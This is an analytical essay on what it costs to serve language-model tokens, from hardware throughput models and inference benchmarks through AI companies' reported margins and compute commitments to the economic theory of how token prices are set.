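The number of tokens a chip produces per second varies far more than its hourly cost. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) explains why with a mathematical model of the hardware. On each pass through a language model, the chip has to fetch the weights from its memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long the pass takes.

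For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, fetching the weights from memory can take far longer than the arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 70 gigabytes and just fit on an H100. The chip's memory delivers 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so fetching the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is about two operations per parameter, which the chip can finish in 0.07 milliseconds. If the chip is generating an answer for only one user, it must fetch the weights again for each token, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

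Reading a prompt is different because the model already has all the tokens, so one fetch can serve all of them. For a 1,000-token prompt, the fetch still takes 21 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes 70, so computation limits the speed and the chip stays busy computing.

Providers reduce the cost of output tokens by batching, or producing the next token for many users in the same pass. Each fetch of the weights then yields one token per user. In this example, memory access and arithmetic take equal time at about 300 users. A chip serving one user would produce 47 tokens a second, which would cost $11.80 per million tokens at Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour. With 300 users, the cost would fall to about 4 cents per million.

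Real machines fall well short of this because they also have to store each user's conversation and, for larger models, pass data between chips. Erdil's full model includes these limits and gives a cost of $0.70 per million output tokens for Llama 3 70B in 16-bit format, against $0.11 if the arithmetic units were always busy. The units are busy about 17% of the time when writing, and Erdil expects at least 50% when reading, so input should cost about a third as much as output. The paper's conclusion gives a wider range, with output costing three to five times as much as input. Most current price lists have a fivefold ratio, at the top of that range.

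One way to narrow the gap between real and ideal cost is to store the weights less precisely, so that each fetch moves fewer bytes. In Erdil's model, producing a million tokens with Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 at 16 bits per weight, $0.37 at 8 bits and $0.23 at 4 bits, not accounting for any loss of quality.

The other is speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it does when processing a prompt. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and the large model accepts 80% of drafted tokens, each pass yields about three tokens instead of one. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. The output follows the same probabilities as the large model's own, so quality is unchanged.

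Erdil found that the model matched commercial hosts' speeds and prices in 2024 well, which is good evidence that it includes the main causes of cost. Erdil says the model wasn't fitted to the data, but did choose one number, for how much customers value speed, to match what hosts were doing. That number affects which speed a host picks but doesn't change what each speed costs. The dollar figures are for the H100, which is now two generations old.

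### What the conversation takes up

Each user's conversation has its own key-value cache, so batching can't spread the cost, and the cache grows with the length of the conversation.

Erdil calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters that stores about 360 kilobytes for each token of context. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes, nearly half of an H100's memory, and the chip has to read all of it to generate each new token. At $2 an hour for the chip, these reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. When a batch has more than seven users with conversations this long, reading their stored context takes longer than reading the model's parameters.

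Developers have responded by redesigning the models. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which requires more arithmetic but makes the same reads cost about a sixth as much. Two models of similar size can therefore cost about the same to run on short conversations but very different amounts on long ones. Long contexts raise the cost of output as well as input, which gives sellers a reason to charge more for long prompts, as OpenAI does.

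Cached input skips the arithmetic, but the provider still has to store the results and fetch them. The best place for them is the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is also the scarcest, so providers move the overflow to the server's ordinary memory or to disks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared two chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 had room for about 43 million tokens of stored context, and 91% of the input it needed was in HBM while it served 384 coding sessions at once. The B200 had room for 22 million, and only 73% was in HBM with about half as many sessions, though ordinary memory supplied nearly another 20%.

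A cache also saves computation only when a request reaches the chips that hold it. In one test with another model, MiniMax M3, four groups of chips each held a quarter of the cache that the others could not use. When a 300,000-token session moved to a different group, that group had to process all of it again. The system reused 28.8% of its input when 96% was possible. Part of the cost of cached input is therefore the engineering needed to route each customer back to the same chips.

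### Models that use some of their parameters at a time

Most large open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design. They divide many of their weights into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few experts. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion for each token, so it needs about a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would need if it used them all.

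The saving on memory is smaller. The provider still has to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters, which take 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, and different users' tokens use different experts. Suppose each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random. By Erdil's equation, one user's token uses 3% of the expert weights, a batch of 32 users uses 64%, and a batch of 100 uses 96%. With many users, the chips fetch nearly the whole model on every pass but do little arithmetic per user, so the provider needs a much larger batch to use their full arithmetic capacity.

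This favours sellers with heavy traffic. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, costs $1.10 per million output tokens at 116 tokens a second per user. Llama 3.1 405B is smaller but uses all its parameters for every token, and it costs $1.31 at 61 tokens a second. However, the DeepSeek-V3 estimate assumes 54 chips and a batch of 247 users, while the Llama estimate assumes eight chips and a batch of 58. A firm with only a few employees online at once would get much less of the benefit.

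### Faster replies and the newest measurements

Larger batches make tokens cheaper by spreading the cost of each pass over more users, but each user waits longer for the next token. A provider that promises fast replies therefore has to run smaller batches. It can also split the model across more chips, but the chips then spend time exchanging results after every layer. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B reaches its highest speed, 152 tokens a second, on 24 H100s and would run slower on more. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 to 200.

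SemiAnalysis measures this trade-off on more than 1,000 chips in a continuously updated benchmark called InferenceX. Its newest test, AgentX, replays 393 anonymised coding sessions that the firm's staff ran with Anthropic's Claude Code. In the DeepSeek V4 runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and the median reply had 413 output tokens. Most of the input came from the cache. The table shows the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro at large owners' hourly rates. The B300 results run to 29 September 2026. The GB200 results come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* and run to 14 October.

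| Tokens per second for each user | B300: tokens per second per chip | B300: cost per million | GB200 rack: tokens per second per chip | GB200 rack: cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87,616 | $0.007 | – | – |
| 50 | 71,955 | $0.009 | – | – |
| 75 | 11,247 | $0.056 | 55,496 | $0.009 |
| 100 | 8,337 | $0.075 | 65,387 | $0.008 |
| 150 | 7,588 | $0.083 | 18,646 | $0.028 |
| 200 | 4,418 | $0.14 | 3,017 | $0.17 |

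These costs are per million tokens of every kind, most of them cached input, so they aren't comparable to output prices. The same model costs far more on ordinary requests with 8,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and no cached input. For such requests, at 50 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 1,599 tokens a second per chip, or $0.30 per million tokens. At 200 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives $1.41 on the B300, ten times the agent figure in the table.

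According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), current fast modes on frontier models run at roughly 100 tokens a second. On the B300, going from 50 to 100 tokens a second raises the cost per token more than eightfold. The GB200 rack at 100 tokens a second costs about as much per token as the B300 at 50. So whether the doubled price that Anthropic and OpenAI charge for fast modes covers the extra cost depends heavily on the seller's hardware. SemiAnalysis thinks fast modes may earn higher margins than ordinary service.

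The GB200 rack appears to be more efficient at 100 tokens a second than at 75, probably because nobody has yet found the best settings for the lower speed. A set-up that gives every user 100 also satisfies someone who asked for 75, so the lower speed should be at least as efficient. Many of these costs will probably fall without any change of hardware. SemiAnalysis' November update, *Agentic inference costs*, reports that GLM 5.2 and 5.3 cost $0.029 per million tokens on the B200 at 100 tokens a second per user, 53% less than on 2 October. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.001 on the B300, down 56% from the same date.

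The benchmark also makes serving look cheaper than it is for most companies, because chip makers and developers of serving software tune their systems for it and its speed targets leave out the wait before the first token. Quilici and colleagues say that some very efficient set-ups make users wait far too long. They describe a software change that raised output by 141% but lengthened the typical wait from 36.5 to 59 seconds, so the provider of a live service might reject it even if it cut costs.

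The rack figures may also be too low. Some set-ups use separate groups of chips for reading and writing, and SemiAnalysis warns that it then divides by the number of chips in one group instead of the total. In one GB200 set-up, 16 chips read and 12 wrote, so leaving out either group would roughly halve the apparent cost. Comparisons between racks and single servers are less reliable than comparisons between two servers of the same type.

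### From measured cost to a host's price

For a rough comparison with a list price, SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* gives August 2026 costs for Moonshot's model at 50 tokens a second per user: $0.080 per million tokens on the GB300 rack, $0.10 on the B300, $0.12 on the B200 and $0.26 on AMD's MI355X. The example session from the price lists above uses about 5.25 million tokens, 95% of them cached, which is close to the AgentX mix. On B300s, the session would cost a large owner about $0.54 in machine time and a company paying retail rental rates about $1.02.

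At Moonshot's launch price, the same session would have cost a customer roughly $2.10 to $2.85, depending on the rate for cache reads. At that price, a large operator that owns its chips would have covered its machine costs with those chips 19 to 26% busy, while a host renting chips at retail rates would have needed 36 to 49%. The successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters and sells for a third less, so if it costs as much to run, those thresholds are 50% higher.

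Using older, cheaper chips does not avoid this. An H200 costs a large owner only $1.22 an hour, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* records just 70 tokens a second per chip at 107 tokens a second per user, which works out to $4.85 per million tokens. The GB300 rack produced 11,814 tokens a second per chip at $0.054 per million. Part of that gap comes from software, since Quilici and colleagues say nobody has concentrated on tuning Kimi K3 for the H200's generation of chips.

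### Idle machines

The benchmark keeps its chips busy, but a company's chips can sit idle when customers send few requests. Patil measured how the request rate affects cost by running three older open-weight models on H100s at 1 to 200 requests a second. Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second, more than Anthropic charged for a much better model, and $0.87 at 25 requests a second.

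The low-traffic figure is the $13.96 hourly rent divided by the number of tokens produced in an hour. At one request a second and 256 tokens per request, the two chips produced about 256 tokens a second, though they could produce more than 4,000. Across all the models and formats, cost at one request a second was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost at full load.

The paper's headline range, from $0.21 to $15.25, is wider because it also mixes different models. Patil tested with random text prompts and mostly steady traffic. The models are small and the rent is high, so the dollar amounts are poor guides to current costs, but the ratios should hold for any underused machine with a fixed hourly cost. Patil also surveyed more than 15 online cost calculators and found that over 90% asked only for the model and the number of tokens, which amounts to assuming the machine is always busy.

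Large sellers can keep their hardware busier by pooling customers in different time zones and filling quiet hours with half-price batch jobs. A company that runs a model for its own staff usually can't do either, so the same formula gives a much higher cost per token.

### Memory prices and power

SemiAnalysis says that HBM prices keep rising but gives no figures, so their effect on the cost of a token is hard to calculate. The B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200 and costs a large owner 31% more per hour, but Quilici and colleagues find that the two cost about the same per unit of work on agent sessions.

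Developers can also reduce memory use by storing a model's weights in fewer bits. Kimi K3 needs about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format, which requires six of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A 3-bit format that Rubin supports would cut that to about 1,090 gigabytes and four chips, according to Ibarra and colleagues, but its effect on quality will depend on how developers convert the weights.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of producing a token. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin produces 70,703 tokens a second per megawatt when each user gets 350 tokens a second, at a cost of $4.18 per million output tokens. These figures and their estimate of $3.57 per chip-hour imply about 3.4 kilowatts of power capacity for each chip, including its share of the rest of the data centre. Using that much power costs $0.27 an hour at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, so doubling the electricity price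 would raise the cost of a token by less than 8%.

The supply of power matters more than its price. Quilici and colleagues call power a critical constraint for the leading AI companies, which can get money more easily than power. A company with a fixed power connection can sell more tokens only by producing more per megawatt, so it may pay extra for chips that do this. Rubin costs a large owner about 50% more per hour than the GB300, but Ibarra and colleagues estimate that it produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt at ordinary speeds and four times as many at 200 tokens a second per user. The Rubin measurements come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

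NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a much larger gain for agent sessions. Such multiples depend on the speed chosen for the comparison. Ibarra and colleagues found a 5.4-fold gain at 300 tokens a second per user, but only because the older rack could barely run at that speed. A buyer who is happy with 50 tokens a second should expect a gain closer to twofold.

### Marginal cost and average cost

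The formula gives an average cost by dividing the hourly expense by the number of tokens produced. The marginal cost of one more request can be far lower. If a machine is already running and its batch has room, an extra request uses a little electricity and slows the other users slightly. For the B300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens a second per user, electricity at the example's $0.12 an hour comes to about $0.0005 per million tokens, compared with an average cost of $0.009.

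A seller can profit from half-price batch jobs at night because the chips cost the same whether or not anyone uses them. Any price above the cost of electricity helps pay for the chips.

Once the machines are full, serving another request requires a new chip or displaces another customer. When chips are scarce, an owner also gives up the rent that someone else would have paid. A large company that spends $2.26 an hour on a B300 could perhaps have rented it out for about $4.25. If the chip is valued at that rent, the company's tokens cost nearly twice as much as they do at the ownership cost. A seller with spare capacity and a seller turning customers away can therefore face very different costs for the same token, and both may change their prices for reasons unrelated to engineering.

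Neither measure includes the cost of training the model, paying researchers or serving free users. A company can charge several times the cost of inference and still lose money overall, so only its accounts can show whether it is profitable.

### Closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can complete the same calculation for their models. The companies don't disclose how many parameters each model has, how many it uses per token, how large its cache is, how precisely it stores its weights or how many users share a batch. They also don't publish what they pay for chips, some of which they design themselves.

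Quilici and colleagues guess that Kimi K3 is in the same size range as Anthropic's Fable 5 and use it as a stand-in. On that assumption, the example session would cost Anthropic about $0.54 on B300s, compared with $5.00 at Fable 5.2's list price. This kind of ratio rests on very little evidence, though many commentators treat it as the profit on a token.

Knowing Fable 5.2's total size would not be enough to determine its cost per token. On the same chip and at the same speed, Kimi K3 cost about 12 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, although it has only 1.75 times as many parameters. Kimi K3 was only weeks old when SemiAnalysis tested it, and its software had been tuned less, but cache design and the number of parameters used per token also affect cost. The session would take about 5 cents of machine time if Fable 5.2 cost as little to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and $2.70, more than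 half the list price, if it cost five times as much as Kimi K3.

The speed of a closed model's replies is weak evidence of its size. Erdil found that the top speed of models that use all their parameters for every token falls with the square root of their size, so if a model with 8 billion parameters reaches 400 tokens a second, one with 70 billion would reach about 135. But sellers choose how fast to serve a model, so a slow reply could come from a large model or a full batch. Speculative decoding and mixture-of-experts designs also change the relationship between size and speed.

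Engineering estimates are therefore much stronger evidence about open-weight models than about closed ones. They suggest that hosts with busy machines can serve even very large open-weight models at well below list price, which leaves room for competition to push prices down. For closed models, they show only that the cost of machine time could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to more than half of the price.

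## What company accounts show about cost and margin

Engineering estimates put the machine cost of a closed model's tokens anywhere from about 1% to more than half of their price. Company accounts can narrow that range because they record what a seller spent. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a US company files before selling shares, on 26 October 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added accounts for the third quarter on 2 November. More amendments followed, and on 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share.

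The 2026 figures are unaudited, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

### Anthropic's revenue and computing bill

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | about $3.4 billion | about 1.40 | –$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | about $5.6 billion | 2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
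| Third | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 | –$0.57 billion |

The revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters are from Rijo. The two later ratios and the third-quarter compute figure are from Sacra, a company research firm. The first-quarter figures are half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The half-year compute total, $8.945 billion, is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

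Anthropic's net losses are far larger, at about $104 billion over nine months, but they have almost nothing to do with tokens. Most of the loss is an accounting charge on money Anthropic borrowed through notes that convert into shares. As the company's valuation rose, so did the recorded value of that debt.

Anthropic calls revenue divided by compute spending its "compute efficiency" (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). As this measure improved, the company's compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*) to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It rose to 58 cents in the third quarter.

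Gross margin counts only the direct cost of serving customers, but Anthropic's compute bill also covers training new models and running experiments, so subtracting those 58 cents from a dollar does not give a gross margin of 42%. Suppose two companies each have $17 billion of revenue and spend $10 billion on compute. One spends $9 billion of that on serving customers and the other spends $2.5 billion. Both have a revenue-to-compute ratio of 1.7, but the first has a gross margin of 47% and the second 85%. If both halved their prices, the second would still cover the cost of serving the same customers, but the first would not.

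### How much of the compute serves customers

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, which gives a gross margin of about 85%. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, treats the figure as an answer to people who doubted that the business could make money. Cost of revenue had risen 135% in a year while revenue rose about 14-fold, so the margin a year earlier was around 12%.

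Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research and development. This can't be compute alone, because Anthropic's whole compute bill for the half-year was $8.945 billion. It probably also includes researchers' pay and other expenses. A safer calculation subtracts the $2.4 billion cost of revenue from the compute bill. Even if all of that cost was compute, the remaining $6.5 billion, or 73% of the bill, went on something other than what Anthropic counts as serving customers.

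The 85% gross margin depends on what Anthropic counts as a cost of serving customers. A developer could report a higher margin by booking the machines that answer free users as a marketing expense, or those its own staff use as research. If a third of the other $6.5 billion had been counted as a cost of serving customers, Anthropic's margin would have been about 72%.

Even if all of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter had gone to serving customers, its gross margin would have been 52%. The same calculation gives 42% for the third quarter. Payment fees and customer support would lower both figures a little. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) used compute data to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That implies serving costs of $6.5 billion, nearly a billion more than Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes, so the estimate was almost certainly too low.

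On average, then, Anthropic sold its services for well above what they cost to run. The accounts don't separate individual models, or tokens from subscriptions. Kahn puts usage fees from business customers at about 80% of first-half revenue, so the average mostly reflects tokens sold through the API.

### Why the third quarter made a loss

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on two items. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

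The short-term compute was about half of the quarter's total. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its plans and it had to buy more at a premium, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, which is only a guess, the same capacity on long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.1 billion instead of a loss.

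Excluding only the donation charge, the company would have made $1.4 billion. Anthropic's own adjusted figure, which also excludes pay in shares, was $2.5 billion. That was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. That forecast was wrong about the reported operating result but roughly right if the donations are excluded.

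Price cuts hurt the quarter's results less than compute costs did. Nolan quotes the filing's estimate that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have been. But Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which have much cheaper cache reads, went on sale only in September, so most of the effect of their price cuts will fall in the fourth quarter.

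How much those cuts hurt depends heavily on the true margin. The example session became 40% cheaper between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If the cost of serving stayed the same, that cut would lower an 85% gross margin to 75%, which is still comfortable, but it would lower a 52% margin to 20%. Anthropic may well have made the new model cheaper to run, in which case the margin fell by less.

### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

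OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so figures for its margins come from leaks. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI kept 70% of its October revenue after the cost of running models for paying users, up from 52% at the end of 2024. In February 2026 the same outlet reported an adjusted gross margin of 33% for 2025, down from 40% the year before, after the cost of inference quadrupled. The two figures cover different periods and seem to count different costs. The first excludes the cost of serving ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of free users, which makes it much higher than a margin that includes them.

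Brookhart and colleagues described OpenAI in July 2026 as a "money-burning competitor" to Anthropic. OpenAI still relies on investors. In *Anthropic更新招股书*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) cites market reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses give audited figures for each line of business. Zhipu's overall gross margin in the first half of 2025 was 50%. Most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, which had a gross margin of 59%. Its cloud service, which includes the API, had a margin of –0.4%, meaning that Zhipu sold tokens for almost exactly what they cost to serve.

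MiniMax had the opposite pattern in the first nine months of 2025. Its platform for developers and businesses had a gross margin of about 69%, while its consumer apps, which brought in most of the revenue, had a margin of about 5%. It spent around $180 million on research and development against revenue of $53 million, so even a 100% gross margin would have left a large loss. These figures are more than a year old, and both companies have since released new models and changed their prices.

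### DeepSeek's theoretical profit

The most detailed public account of what it costs to serve a model is still *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, a short document that DeepSeek published in March 2025. It covers 24 hours at the end of February. DeepSeek used an average of 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, and valued each chip at $2 an hour, for a daily cost of $87,072. The servers handled 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. At the list prices of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, those tokens would have sold for $562,027.

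DeepSeek described this as a "cost profit margin" of 545%, or profit divided by cost. Companies normally report margin as a share of revenue, and by that measure it is 84.5%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower than the theoretical figure. Many of the tokens went to free users of its website and app. Others came from V3, which was priced at about half as much as R1, and API customers got discounts of up to 75% at night. Charging V3's prices for every token would have brought in about $281,000. DeepSeek needed to collect 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the cost of its machines, but it didn't disclose what share it collected.

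The cost estimate was also favorable to DeepSeek. The company moved servers to research at night, when traffic fell, and counted only the time they spent on inference. Counting the peak number of servers, 278, for the whole day would have raised the cost to about $107,000. The $2 rate was an assumption, and the calculation left out salaries and training. The disclosure is good evidence that a busy operator could serve a large model for a small fraction of R1's list price, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek made a profit.

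| Company and period | What the margin covers | Margin | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Whole business | about 85% | Calculated from unaudited accounts |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Whole business | about 44% | PitchBook's estimate before the filing |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Paying users only | 70% | Press report of internal figures |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Adjusted gross margin | 33% | Press report of internal figures |
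| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | Cloud service | –0.4% | Audited |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Developer and business platform | about 69% | Audited |
| DeepSeek, one day in February 2025 | All tokens, as if sold at R1's prices | 84.5% | Company's theoretical calculation |

### Are tokens sold below cost?

People who think prices are subsidised reason that AI developers lose money, that investors cover the losses so that developers can win customers, and that prices will have to rise once investors want a return. Before Anthropic's filing, the website The State of AI warned that thin margins now would lead to pressure on prices later. Cordle argued in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that Anthropic needs high token prices to justify its valuation and low ones to keep customers adopting its products, and can't have both.

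Some figures support their view. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has made an operating profit in only one of the past seven quarters. Zhipu's cloud service earned nothing towards the company's research costs. OpenAI's reported margin for 2025 was low and falling.

The usual reply is that serving customers is profitable and the money goes on training and growth. Anthropic's cost of revenue and MiniMax's platform both strongly support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and calls Anthropic profitable, since its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half and it had spent little of the $141 billion it had raised. Cash from operations reached $6.6 billion over the first nine months. Cash flow makes a company look more profitable, though, because it leaves out staff pay in shares, which is a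 cost to the owners.

The reply also has a weakness, because training is a recurring expense. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and a developer that stopped training would soon be selling an older model against rivals' newer ones. To survive over several years, a developer has to charge enough to cover research as well as serving.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's second quarter, when it made an operating profit of $974 million after all of that quarter's research spending. At the prices and volumes of spring 2026, its revenue therefore covered both research and the cost of serving customers. Those prices have since fallen, but the quarter shows that a frontier developer can cover its research without charging more per token, provided it sells enough tokens. OpenAI has not published accounts, so nobody can yet say whether the same is true of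 it.

Subsidy is more plausible for particular customers than for the average one. Willison's $100 subscription gave him about $1,000 of tokens at API prices. If serving tokens costs 15% of their list price, his use cost about $150, so the company lost money on him while keeping a high margin overall. Light subscribers and API customers would cover the difference. Heavy subscribers therefore have more reason to fear a price rise than firms that already pay by the token, because sellers can cut subscription allowances without announcing a new price.

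Zhipu's zero margin is less worrying for buyers than it first appears, because if a developer raises the price of an open-weight model, customers can move to a third-party host that doesn't have to pay for training.

### Fixed commitments and the incentive to cut prices

As of the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion falls due by September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due as late as 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or depends on conditions such as partners obtaining financing, according to 吕. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value.

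The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace ($67.8 billion). Anthropic can meet it from savings, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale brought in about $79 billion more before fees. The later bills are harder to meet, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

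Customers have promised the company much less. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

A seller with high fixed costs and idle machines can raise its profit by cutting list prices, as it does by selling half-price batch jobs at night. Suppose it has paid $100 million for a year's capacity and sells 60% of it for $120 million. A 20% price cut raises profit if sales grow by more than 25%, to above 75% of capacity, because the extra tokens cost little beyond electricity. If the machines were already full, the same cut with 25% growth in sales would bring in no extra revenue, and the seller would have to rent more machines to serve the new demand.

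In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic looked much more like the seller with full machines, which makes its September price cuts a little surprising. Competition from OpenAI and Google, or models that are cheaper to run, could explain them. But as the long-term capacity arrives, Anthropic will have idle chips and large fixed bills if demand grows more slowly than it planned, and raising prices would only leave more chips idle. Heavy spending on capacity is therefore a reason to cut prices until the capacity is full, even if the seller never recovers what it paid. This is the main problem with the claim that prices must rise because developers have spent so much. Kahn notes that Anthropic lists being forced to lower token prices among the risks to investors.

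The company is also trying to make its revenue as fixed as its costs. It offers large customers discounted token rates if they sign multi-year deals that they can't cancel and that require a minimum spend. A customer who accepts gets a lower price today but may still be paying that minimum when a cheaper model, open-weight or closed, would do the work.

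## Economic theory of how sellers set token prices

Production cost sets a floor on the price of a token, and Anthropic's accounts show that a seller can charge several times that cost. How much more a seller can charge depends on the buyer's alternatives. A buyer using an open-weight model can move to another host and keep the same weights, while a buyer leaving a closed model has to accept a different one, which may do the work less well.

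### Hosts selling the same weights

Suppose two hosts run the same open-weight model at the same speed, and both have idle chips. If one charges $0.50 per million tokens, the other can take its customers by charging $0.49. They keep undercutting each other until the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and two sellers are enough to produce it.

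While chips sit idle, marginal cost is little more than electricity, a small fraction of average cost. Hosts that sold at marginal cost for long would not recover the price of their chips, so some would close or stop buying more. The remaining chips would fill up and the price would rise. Over several years the price should therefore stay near average cost, falling below it when hosts have spare capacity and rising above it when they are full. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that tokens can't be stored, so hosts can't smooth out these swings by producing at night and selling by day.

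Actual prices fit this theory loosely. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosts on the Chinese routing service AI Ping in late 2025. For popular models, most hosts listed a price within 5% of the developer's own, which suggests that they copied it instead of starting from their costs. Customers put little pressure on hosts to lower prices, since 77% of the default routing settings favoured performance over cost. Several coauthors work for AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that hosts differ, so the finding that list prices barely differ is more believable. Even so, routing requests for Qwen3-32B among several hosts cost 38% less than the official price.

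He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, found wider price gaps. For each of six open-weight models, the most expensive host charged between 1.5 and 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. Higher prices went with faster replies in all 21 of their large-scale comparisons. Fast replies require smaller batches, so part of the gap reflects higher costs rather than profit.

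Hosts that charged more did not give better answers. In a small test, the same Llama 3.3 70B model answered 40% of maths questions correctly at one host and 75% at another. The cheapest host scored more than five points below the best one in 5 of 18 combinations of model and task. Buyers who can't see such differences have good reason to distrust the lowest price, so hosts gain less from undercutting each other. By measuring quality, buyers could choose the cheapest accurate, reliable host and pay a median of 50% less than at the most expensive one.

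### The most a closed seller can charge

Buyers of a closed model also compare it with the alternatives, but the comparison has to include the quality of the work. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add up three costs for each task: the token bill, the value of the time spent waiting and the expected loss from errors. Leaving waiting aside, a task costs the buyer:

- with the closed model: closed price + loss from a failed task × closed model's failure rate
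- with the open-weight model: open price + loss from a failed task × open model's failure rate + switching cost per task

The buyer stays with the closed model as long as the first total is no higher than the second. Rearranging gives the largest premium the closed seller can charge:

closed price − open price ≤ loss from a failed task × difference in success rates + switching cost per task

Both prices are per task, so a model that uses more tokens has a higher price here even if its list price per token is the same. If the open-weight model is slower, the value of the extra time users spend waiting adds to the premium.

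The loss from a failed task varies enormously. It includes the staff time needed to notice the mistake and redo the work, plus any damage done in the meantime. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the loss from a wrong medical diagnosis at $333, by multiplying a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500. They also quote a figure of about $1,000. Neither figure includes the harm to the patient. At $333 per failure, raising the success rate by one percentage point is worth $3.33 per task, more than the $3.00 token bill for the example session on Opus 5.5.

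Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model. Their advice holds only if that model succeeds more often on the firm's own tasks. If a cheaper model does equally well, the size of the loss from a failed task makes no difference to the choice, and the seller of the more powerful model can charge a premium only for the trouble of switching.

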